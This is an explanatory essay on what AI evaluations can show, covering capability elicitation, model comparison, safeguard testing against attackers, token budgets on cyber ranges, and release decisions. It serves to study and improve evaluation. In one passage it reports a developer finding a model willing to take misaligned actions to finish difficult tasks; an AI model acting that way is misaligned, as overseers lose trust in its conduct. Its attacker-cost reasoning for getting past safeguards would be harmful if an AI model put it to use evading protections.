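# What an AI evaluation can show: capability, comparison, safeguards and readiness for release

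## The four questions and the terms needed to tell them apart

An AI evaluation tests an artificial intelligence system by giving it questions, tasks or scenarios, recording what it does, and scoring or describing the result. One form is the benchmark, a standard set of items that every system faces under the same conditions. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) traces benchmarks back to the 1980s. For a long time researchers used them chiefly to see whether a new method beat an old one. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), people now read benchmark scores as a sign of how useful a model will be in the world, often without enough evidence for the link.

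Developers also run evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, but the terms for these evaluations are ambiguous. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to mean tests of whether a system is safe to deploy, while firms considering the system use the same phrase to mean tests of whether it can take over some of their work. The European Union's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying the risks it poses.

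In an invented example, a developer runs a language model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The model completes 62 of 100 exercises, declines to attempt 20 and fails the other 18. Four people draw different conclusions from this one result. The first concludes that the model can carry out attacks of this kind. The second recalls that a rival model completed 55 and concludes that this one is better. The third concludes from the 20 refusals that the model's protections against misuse work. The fourth is an executive at the company, whose policy calls for stronger security at a score of 80, and she concludes that the company can release the model as it stands.

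The score doesn't establish any of this. The model completed 62 exercises with a particular set of tools and amount of computing, and might complete more if given better tools or more computing. The rival may have had worse tools or less computing. The refusals were responses to plain requests, and nobody tried to get around them. The executive's inference is the most dangerous, because the score counts every refusal as a failure. A user who got past the refusals might have a system that completes as many as 82 exercises, which is above the company's own threshold.

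### What goes into a test

A *model* is the trained network that takes in text or other data and produces an output. A *system* is the model plus whatever surrounds it in use. Much of that is the *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, tracks what it has done, and lets it try again after a mistake. The harness hardly mattered when evaluators treated models as chatbots, which answer one question at a time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations for outside evaluators, explains that it matters now because a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed steps, but never finish it in a simpler one. OpenAI's model GPT‑5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context during a long run.

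The *budget* is the limit a test sets on the system's tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), attempts, time and money. It can change a score substantially. OpenAI cites a cyber range evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the largest budget AISI tried.

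The *configuration* consists of the model version, its settings, the harness, the tools, and which safeguards were on or off. A model's name does not identify a configuration, so two people can both truthfully report a score for "GPT‑5.5" after testing rather different things.

A *safeguard* is a protection against misuse or unauthorised action. Some safeguards are outside the model, such as input and output filters, monitoring, access limits and account bans. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is also a safeguard, but it changes the model itself, so a tester cannot simply switch it off.

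*Capability* is what a system can do when somebody makes a serious effort to get it to succeed. *Elicitation* is that effort, made through prompts, tools, settings and repeated attempts. A success proves that the system can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds.

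OpenAI's glossary also distinguishes an evaluation, which is one particular test or measurement, from an *assessment*, which is the broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. An assessment may draw on several evaluations, as well as documents, interviews and a review of how the company works. For example, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Part of the reason for this arrangement is that some of the relevant information is too sensitive for Anthropic to publish, so a reader outside the company could not reach the same judgement from published scores. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, wants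 assessments of this kind to start from the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator would then verify or falsify.

### Validity belongs to the inference

People can draw a wrong conclusion from a well-made test. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives an example from biology. If testers add errors to published laboratory protocols and a model finds them, that is direct evidence that the model can find added errors, but not that it could help a user work out why a real experiment failed. The two abilities may well overlap, but the test did not measure the overlap.

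In educational and psychological testing, *validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. On this view, no test is valid or invalid in itself, because the same score can support one inference but not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which applies the idea to AI, quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." This view is widely held, and professional testing organisations endorse it, though some measurement theorists disagree.

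Salaudeen and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure with three steps:

1. Decide what the claim is about, which they call its object. The object may be a *criterion*, something that a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook. Or it may be a *construct*, something abstract that no one can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness.
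2. State the claim explicitly. "Model A can be used as a calculator" and "model A is intelligent" are the examples in the Stanford HAI brief, which members of the same team wrote.
3. Find or gather the evidence, and ask whether it supports that claim. Accuracy at arithmetic may well support the claim about the calculator. It does very little for the claim about intelligence.

The main example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Solving them is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the techniques overlap. It is weak evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, which Olympiad problems barely test.

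The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs, and the kind of evidence changes too. If the claim is only that the model can complete exercises like those in the cyber range, the evaluator has to show that the exercises cover the variety of such tasks (*content validity*) and, if the claim is meant to hold in other settings, that the result carries over to them (*external validity*). A claim that the model could break into a company's real network requires evidence that scores on the range predict success against real networks (*criterion validity*). A claim that the model has the skill of an expert hacker involves a construct, so the score should correlate with other measures of hacking skill but not with unrelated things, such as having memorised published solutions (*construct validity*).

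Imperfect tests can still be useful under this approach. Olympiad scores, for example, do not measure reasoning in general, but they can support a narrower claim. The approach is less well suited to more ambitious claims. Validating a claim about a construct requires a worked-out account of how the construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe, and Salaudeen and colleagues concede that the field has no such account for AI. For simplicity, they also consider one measurement at a time, although they say a claim should rest on many. Someone deciding on a release has many results, some of which may conflict, and the three steps do not include a way to weigh them against each other.

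They do warn that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the pass mark is in the wrong place. To decide on release, the executive with the policy line at 80 needs a reason to think that danger begins at about 80, and running the exercises carefully will not provide one.

### Where the four questions come from

The division into capability, comparison, safeguards and release readiness combines distinctions that different organisations drew for their own purposes. In an explainer for policymakers, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts safety evaluations into two groups. *Model safety evaluations* assess only a model's outputs, to find out whether the model is capable. *Contextual safety evaluations* examine what happens when people use the model, to find out whether it is useful to them. CSET separates them because a model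 may give correct information about a pathogen that anyone could have found on the internet. To learn whether the model makes a difference, researchers run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. CSET reports that in one such study, on planning biological attacks, participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was.

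CSET's distinction is useful, but it groups different kinds of evaluation together. It puts comparisons between two models in the same group as tests of what one model can do. It also puts attempts to break through a model's protections in the same group as uplift studies, though a safeguard may hold even when the model would not have helped an attacker without it.

OpenAI draws a finer division in its playbook of May 2026. It sorts the claims that evaluations test into three kinds and attaches a different set-up to each:

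- *Capability elicitation* asks whether a model can plausibly produce the capability in question. The evaluator should use the strongest credible set-up, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use.
- *Comparison* asks how different models perform under equivalent conditions. The evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and uses either one shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance.
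- *Safeguard performance* asks how robust the protections are against a given behaviour or attack. The evaluator should mount the strongest credible attack for the kind of adversary in question.

These instructions conflict, which is the best argument for keeping the claims separate. The ideal way to find out what a system can do is to build a harness specifically for it, but if two systems each have their own harness, a difference in their scores may come from the harnesses. OpenAI allows comparisons between systems that each run in their own best set-up, provided that the report labels the result as a comparison of whole systems. METR instead uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch when it estimates "time horizon". This is how long a task, in human working time, an AI agent can complete at a given level of reliability. When METR expanded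 the tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and tested models again.

The playbook's central advice is to push models harder in testing, which tends to make a model look more dangerous and its safeguards weaker. It is hard to see that advice as self-serving, even though these evaluators test OpenAI's products and the playbook asks them to use Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, as a baseline for the company's models.

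The playbook's list rightly omits release readiness, which no test measures. Release readiness is a judgement about whether all the evidence justifies making a given configuration available to given users. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before developers decide. Each of the playbook's three kinds of claim informs that decision. The developer needs to know what malicious users could do with the system, whether the safeguards would stop them, and often whether the new model is any worse than the one already on the market. Facts that no test produces matter too. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that much depends on what people use a model for and who gets access to it. The risk that remains after safeguards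 and access limits are applied is the *residual risk*, and the decision depends on whether that risk is acceptable.

### Propensity is a further question

*Propensity* is how a system tends to behave when nobody is trying to draw out a particular behaviour. It can differ from what the system is able to do, just as a locksmith is able to burgle houses but usually doesn't. The textbook chapter *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025) lists capability and propensity as separate properties for evaluators to measure. A capability test cannot measure propensity, because the tester is trying hard to produce a particular behaviour.

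In a footnote in the playbook, OpenAI says it does not try to resolve how outside evaluators should test claims about propensity or misalignment (roughly, a model's pursuit of ends its developers did not intend). One difficulty is that a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour testers have to look for.

Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), by contrast, focuses on propensity. It defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm "rather than measuring specific capabilities". The question for each input is whether the model did the right thing. This definition is narrower than common usage. CSET counts tests of dangerous knowledge among its model safety evaluations. Nine months before the guidance, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document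 that accompanied the model's release, also listed tests for dangerous capabilities among its "safety evaluations", alongside tests of safeguards and an assessment of alignment. A reader who sees the phrase "passed its safety evaluations" therefore has to find out which kind they were.

Propensity is also more than one quantity. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used statistical methods from educational testing to analyse the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three separate factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A model that refuses nearly everything could have the same average score across the benchmarks as one that refuses little and rarely misleads.

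Refusals can be evidence about propensity or safeguards, since a trained habit of refusing is both a tendency of the model and a protection against misuse. Which one a test measures depends on the tester's method. Counting refusals of the sort of requests that ordinary users send measures propensity, while trying to get around the refusals tests the safeguard. The 20 refusals on the imaginary cyber range are results of the first kind, so they provide little evidence about how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

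The release decision also takes into account evidence about propensity. In a risk document on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model is willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic also believes that the model has no dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risks under examination. Both statements are about what the model is inclined to do, and a capability test score, high or low, would not support either of them.

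### The four questions side by side

The last column of the table lists the mistakes that do the most harm when the concern is a dangerous system. For someone buying an AI system to do useful work, the worse mistake about capability is the opposite one, assuming that the firm's own staff will succeed with the system because experts did. The *attack success rate* in the row on safeguards is the share of attempts that get past the protections, for a stated attacker, budget and definition of success.

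| Question | Form of the claim | What the evaluator examines | What stays fixed | Usual statistic | Most harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | "System A can do tasks of type X." | The system in the strongest credible set-up | Tasks, scoring and a stated budget | Success rate at that budget, with the cost per success | Taking failure under weak elicitation for inability |
| Comparison | "System A does better than system B under these conditions." | Both systems on the same tasks | Tasks, scoring, budget, and one harness or a set chosen in advance | Difference between the scores, with its margin of error | Crediting the model with a difference that came from the set-up |
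| Safeguards | "These protections hold against this attacker." | The protected configuration under attack | The safeguards, the attacker's skill and budget, and the definition of success | Attack success rate, and the effort that a successful attack took | Taking resistance to a weak attack for resistance to a strong one |
| Release readiness | "The developer may make this configuration available to these users." | All the evidence, from tests and from elsewhere | The configuration, the users, and the level of risk that the developer will accept | No single statistic; a reasoned judgement of residual risk | Treating one favourable score as permission to release |

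## Capability: what a system can do when pushed

A capability claim is about what a system *can* do, but an evaluator only sees what it did. Similarly, a sleeping pianist is still able to play, even though she isn't playing. Philosophers have long explained this with a conditional: a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try.

Applying this idea to a language model doesn't require settling whether the model really tries to do anything. In the adapted version, a model can do a task if there is some combination of prompt, tools and settings under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task.

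An evaluator can check for "trying" in this thin sense by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model told to answer 57 to everything fails the first check, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

The definition also excludes refusals, since they aren't attempts. Setting aside the 20 refusals in the invented cyber test leaves 62 successes in 80 exercises, a success rate of 78%. Using this rate to measure capability assumes that the refused exercises were no harder than the others, which may be false if the model refuses the most serious attacks. The more results the evaluator excludes, the weaker the evidence for a general claim.

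Anyone who dislikes a failure can abuse this account by deciding that the model wasn't trying, so the evaluator has to choose her test for whether it was trying before she sees the results. The word "reliably" is also vague, and what success rate matters depends on the task. A 98% success rate may be too low for software that pays invoices, while a 2% success rate at breaking into a power station is alarming.

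### Setting up the test

The evaluator first defines the ability precisely enough that someone else could decide whether a given task counts. "Offensive cyber skill" is too vague. "Completing a multi-stage attack on a small, undefended corporate network" is much better, and is close to CyberScoop's description of AISI's cyber ranges as simulated attacks on small, undefended enterprise networks. Success on these ranges is not yet evidence about attacks on a network that a security team is monitoring.

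Evaluators should define a dangerous capability based on how the harm would happen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice among the AI developers in that industry body, gives an example from biology. If experts believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the evaluator should test whether the model can help a novice complete laboratory procedures.

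The tasks then have to cover the definition, and the evaluator needs a dependable way of checking success. This is easier with cyber tasks. In a capture-the-flag task, the system has to find a hidden piece of text (the flag) by breaking in, and a program can check whether it has the right one. Open-ended answers need a judge, which is often another language model. *Best Practice* (July 2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It asks evaluators to compare a model judge's marks with human marks on a sample of answers. It also warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily instead of the ability they care about.

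Next the evaluator decides what to do about safeguards. If the claim concerns the underlying model, she needs to set them aside, because otherwise she can't tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. The developer can switch off the filters for her and may be able to supply a version without refusal training. If the claim concerns what customers can do with the product as sold, the safeguards stay on. The International Network wants the report to state which safeguards were on, why, and what the evaluator did to get around them.

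The evaluator then begins the elicitation itself, trying different prompts, adding tools, changing the harness and adjusting the reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before it answers. She reads the transcripts of failed runs, and if the model misread an instruction or gave the right answer in the wrong format, she fixes the set-up and runs the test again.

The danger is that she ends up with a set-up that suits the quirks of her practice items and does worse on anything else. To prevent this, the International Network recommends dividing the items into three sets, with no item in more than one:

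- The *exploratory set* has about 2 to 5 items, which the evaluator uses for trying things by hand and reading the responses.
- The *tuning set* has 70–80% of the items, and she uses it to choose the prompts, settings and other parts of the set-up.
- The *evaluation set* has the remaining 20–30%. She does not look at it during tuning, and uses it only for the result that she reports.

The percentages are a rule of thumb. Exploring and tuning depend on the absolute number of items, so an evaluator with thousands of items doesn't need to use 70% of them for tuning. The rule is harder to apply when items are scarce. A quarter of AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks is about 18 tasks. If a system solved half of those, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 23 percentage points either way. A cyber range can't be split at all, because it is one long task.

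One way to avoid overfitting is to tune the harness very little. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used one simple harness for all the models and tasks in their main experiment and did not adapt it to any benchmark. This approach probably leaves some capability undiscovered, and they describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

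The International Network wrote its guidance mainly for tests in which a model answers questions. The Network says many of the practices also apply to agents (systems that take many steps on their own), but it leaves the further problems that agents raise to others. The guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, which requested comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026). So the recommended split is recent official advice, and there is little evidence yet of how well it works for long agent tasks.

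Before the final run, the evaluator sets the budget and does a small trial. If the trial scores are far below the developer's published scores, the company hosting the model may be running a degraded version. The evaluator also needs several attempts per item, because a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove deliberate randomness.

The result depends on the whole configuration and budget. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides these into the system's identity and its operational context. A careful report gives both: "With this harness, these tools and 50 million tokens per attempt, version 2 solved 11 of the 18 held-out tasks." Saying only that version 2 scores 61% leaves out most of what a reader would need.

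### Success proves more than failure

A verified success shows that the model has the ability in the set-up tested. To verify it, the evaluator has to rule out that the model exploited a flaw in the scoring or remembered a published answer, and consider whether it succeeded by luck. A model could plausibly guess the right answer to a question with four options, but it has almost no chance of completing a 32-step attack by luck. In their analysis of individual tasks, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs.

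Failure is much harder to interpret than success. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions and could have wrongly concluded that none of the models could complete the range.

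This is a general problem with long tasks. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software engineering tasks, AISI found the smallest number of tokens that any system had needed to solve it. That number grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, and on the same trend a week-long task would need billions. The results varied a lot, and human working time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. But if the pattern roughly holds, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for a dangerous capability.

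Failures can still be good evidence when there are many of them and the evaluator has varied the set-up. It helps if performance has stopped improving as the budget grows. Even then, the plateau holds only for the particular way in which the system spent its tokens. HealthBench, a set of medical questions, illustrates this well. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million improved the average score by only 0.3 points, which looks like a ceiling. Yet when they divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. (They counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median.)

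A plateau shows an evaluator that more of the same effort wouldn't help much. The discussion of release covers whether a developer can base a safety argument on a model's inability.

### What the harness and the budget change

The context window is the amount of text that a model can take in at once, and long tasks overflow it. *Compaction* is one solution. In McFadyen and colleagues' set-up, whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier steps, and the harness replaced them with the summary. The model could then continue the task, but without the details of those steps.

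Compaction improved GPT‑5.5's results on OpenAI's cyber ranges without any change to the trained network. Testing the model only without compaction would have underestimated it, and the score would not have revealed the error. This shows that an ordinary engineering choice can change a model's measured capability. It doesn't show that compaction helps every model, because the comparison covers only one company's model on that company's own ranges.

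Compaction also makes large budgets useful. A token budget usually includes everything the model reads, and the model rereads its context at every step, so the count climbs quickly. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that 250 steps on one software benchmark used about 16 million tokens. Until late 2025, extra budget seldom helped much in cyber tests, because the models lost track of the task or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), on joint work with the company Irregular, reports that newer models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that it can't say exactly how much of the improvement comes from the harness and how much from the models.

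OpenAI's figure of a gain of up to 59% from a tenfold increase in token budget comes from AISI's cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps. The score is the number of steps the system completes, so it measures partial progress through the attack. AISI averaged ten runs of up to 100 million tokens for each of the three strongest models it had tested at the time. It ran several older models five times at that budget, with more runs at 10 million tokens. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16.

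The 59% is the biggest gain, not the typical one. OpenAI doesn't say whether it is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points, which would be a much larger change. Performance was still rising, so the scores at 100 million tokens were lower bounds, and this matters more for a capability claim than the exact figure.

Later results support this, though they partly reflect better models. CyberScoop reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT‑5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, three of five models were still improving on "The Last Ones" at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it had reached its limit, and the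 newest, Mythos Preview, had done so near the top.

Larger budgets help more on some tasks than on others. The table gives averages from McFadyen and colleagues, who ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The fourth column shows the gain from exceeding the budget that published tests typically use. The last column compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones that share the same total budget and count as a success if any one of them succeeds.

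| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain, in percentage points | One long attempt → ten shorter ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% → 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% → 65.3% |
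| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on its own point scale) | 50.1% → 78.4% |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks came from increasing token budgets that were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens on the same benchmarks improved performance by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Ten shorter attempts did better than one long one on average, but on FrontierMath the three newest models did worse with shorter attempts, presumably because each attempt ran out of tokens before making much progress.

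AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where a system can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This hypothesis would explain much of the pattern, including the strong results in cybersecurity, but the weak response to extra computing power on HealthBench could also have come from the harness or the automatic judge.

The token budget can have a large effect on a model's measured capability. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A government assessing the risk might reasonably respond differently to these two estimates.

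### Accuracy, repeated attempts and cost

*Mean accuracy* is the share of all attempts that succeed. It is a sensible statistic for a buyer who will run each task once, but it doesn't show how consistently a model solves each task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates the tasks that a model solves on every attempt (the floor) from those that it solves on at least one (the ceiling). In one of its invented cases, a model solves nine out of ten tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth, so the floor, ceiling and mean are all 90%. In another, a model solves the same nine tasks on some attempts, but none of them on all four. The ceiling is still 90% because the model can solve the same tasks as the first, but the floor is zero because it can't solve any of them reliably.

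*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know *p*. She makes *n* attempts, sees *c* successes, and calculates what share of the possible groups of *k* attempts include at least one success. With one success in five attempts, there are ten possible pairs and four include the success, so her estimate of pass@2 is 40%.

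She has to do this for each task and then average the results, rather than put the average accuracy over many tasks into the formula. A system that averages 2% might succeed 2% of the time on every task, in which case repetition helps a great deal. Or it might always solve two tasks in a hundred and never solve the rest, in which case repetition doesn't help.

Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. An attacker knows when he has got into a network, but a patient given ten different pieces of medical advice doesn't know which one is right. McFadyen and colleagues normally gave credit if any answer in a run was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points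 without it.

The third statistic is the *expected cost per success*, which AISI credits to Irregular. It is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider it because a system with a low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap.

Suppose each attempt at an attack costs $20 and 2% of attempts succeed. The expected cost per success is $20 ÷ 0.02, or $1,000, which many criminals could afford, so a score of 2% is less harmless than it looks. If the attempts are independent, an attacker has about an even chance of at least one success in 35 attempts, which cost $700. A 95% chance takes 149 attempts, which cost just under $3,000.

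Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts, at $20 each, and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100, which is more than 5% whenever *p* is below about 3%. She can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is no higher than about 3%. A system with a 2% success rate would produce no successes in 100 attempts about 13% of the time. After spending $2,000, she still can't rule out that an attacker could succeed for less than $700 on average. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, which would cost $60,000.

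The 3% limit accounts only for chance, and it applies only to the prompt, tools and budget that she used. The model could succeed much more often with a better harness. The assumption that attempts are independent may also fail, in either direction. If the model lacks some piece of knowledge, attempt 200 will fail for the same reason as attempt 1. A real target may also notice the early failures and block the attacker.

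Costs in real tests are similar to those in the example. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Single runs are affordable, but estimating precisely how often a rare success occurs takes a great many of them.

### How much effort is enough

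One objection is that this process has no natural end. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on its cyber tasks by roughly the same amount, and an evaluator can always double the budget again, though each doubling costs more than the last. AISI mentions a test by the research organisation Epoch in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing piece of software. The evaluator can also keep improving the harness. If "maximum elicitation" means stopping only when nothing more could help, she will never stop, and her results will eventually come from an effort that no real user would make. OpenAI accepts that a test with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

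The usual reply, which OpenAI's playbook also gives, is that the effort put into elicitation should match a stated user or attacker. The International Network says that elicitation need only aim at the level the claim requires, not at the upper bound. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets bear on what well-resourced groups could do, while results at small budgets bear on what everybody else could do. In the example above, an attacker with $100 gets five attempts and has about a 10% chance of at least one success, while an attacker with $500 has about a 40% chance. The evaluator can report both figures for the same system.

 

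This reply is sound, but it leaves the evaluator with the difficult choice of which attacker to assume. Assuming a weak attacker will produce a reassuring result, so she should base the choice on an account of the threat and make it before she sees any results. As AISI notes, the cost per token keeps falling, so a budget that only a government could afford this year may later be within a criminal gang's means. A dated limit in dollars is therefore more informative than a limit in tokens alone, and the evaluator may need to repeat the test when prices change.

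AISI and Irregular offer a more mechanical way to choose a budget: the evaluator can plot the cost per success at different budgets and look for the lowest point. The cost per success is high at very small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing still lets a model complete new tasks.

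The lowest point is a good estimate of what a cost-conscious attacker would do, but the model's success rate may keep rising well beyond it. A government agency determined to get into one particular network may pay ten times the most efficient price, so a test meant to cover such an agency needs a similarly large budget.

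## Comparison: which system does better under the same conditions

A comparison estimates the difference between two systems. If they score 62% and 56%, the result of interest is the gap of 6 percentage points, and the evaluator has to make sure that the gap comes from the systems and not from how she tested them. This can be easier than measuring capability, because a flaw that affects both systems equally doesn't change the gap. For example, a clumsy prompt that lowers both scores by 10 points understates what each system can do but leaves the difference at 6 points. Comparison is also harder in one way, since anything that varies between the two tests can produce a gap between equally capable systems.

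The evaluator gives both systems the same tasks, scoring, budget and tools, or chooses these by a rule that she fixes before she sees any results. For example, she might run each system in the harness that its developer recommends. The harnesses will differ, but she can't pick them to help a favourite. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is strictest about scoring, which it wants to be comparable in every case. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn, since a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one.

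Two systems can be compared on the same budget in tokens or in dollars. Both comparisons are fair, but they could have different winners. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), a technology news report, OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as the company's earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol, but only about 75% more per task at maximum effort, so it seems to use roughly 30% fewer tokens per task. An equal token budget would not account for Astra's higher price, while an equal dollar budget would give it only 40% as many tokens as Sol.

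### Comparing models and comparing systems

In a *model-to-model comparison*, both models run in the same harness with the same tools, so that only the model changes. If model A scores 6 points higher than model B, a reader can conclude that replacing B with A in this harness would raise the score by about 6 points on similar tasks. A might still lose in a different harness that has a feature B depends on and this one lacks.

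In a *system-to-system comparison*, each model runs in its own best harness. The result can show that one complete package does better than the other, which is what a firm choosing between two coding agents needs to know. It doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the model, so it is a weak guide for a firm that plans to put the model into its own software.

GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares systems in this second way. According to Tamindir's Turkish news report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), the test consists of long tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, with a limit of eight hours each. Where possible, each model ran in its developer's own agent software. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most tasks, at 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT‑6 Astra at 9.6%.

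This order applies to the products with their safeguards on. SemiAnalysis believes that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra moves up to first place when it leaves out the three fields the filters affected. The order also changes when the systems are ranked by cost. The average cost per task was $51.41 for Opus 5.5, $16.29 for Carbon and $53.99 for Astra. Dividing by the success rates gives an expected cost per success of about $430, $150 and $560, which makes Carbon by far the cheapest.

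### How large the difference is

Suppose an evaluator runs systems A and B once each on the same 200 tasks. A solves 124 (62%) and B solves 112 (56%). The full results are:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 104 | 20 | 124 |
| A fails | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

The difference is 6 points, and she needs a margin of error for it. If she treats the two sets of runs as independent, as though each system had faced its own random sample of tasks, the standard error is

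SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n ],

where p_A and p_B are the two success rates and n is the number of tasks. Here that is √[(0.2356 + 0.2464)/200], or 4.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the result is 6 ± 9.6 points. On this calculation, B could easily be the better system.

But both systems faced the same tasks. A hard task is usually hard for both and an easy one easy for both, so much of the variation in their scores is shared and cancels out when she subtracts one from the other. A paired calculation takes this into account. With b for the number of tasks that only A solves and c for the number that only B solves, the difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

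SE = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n.

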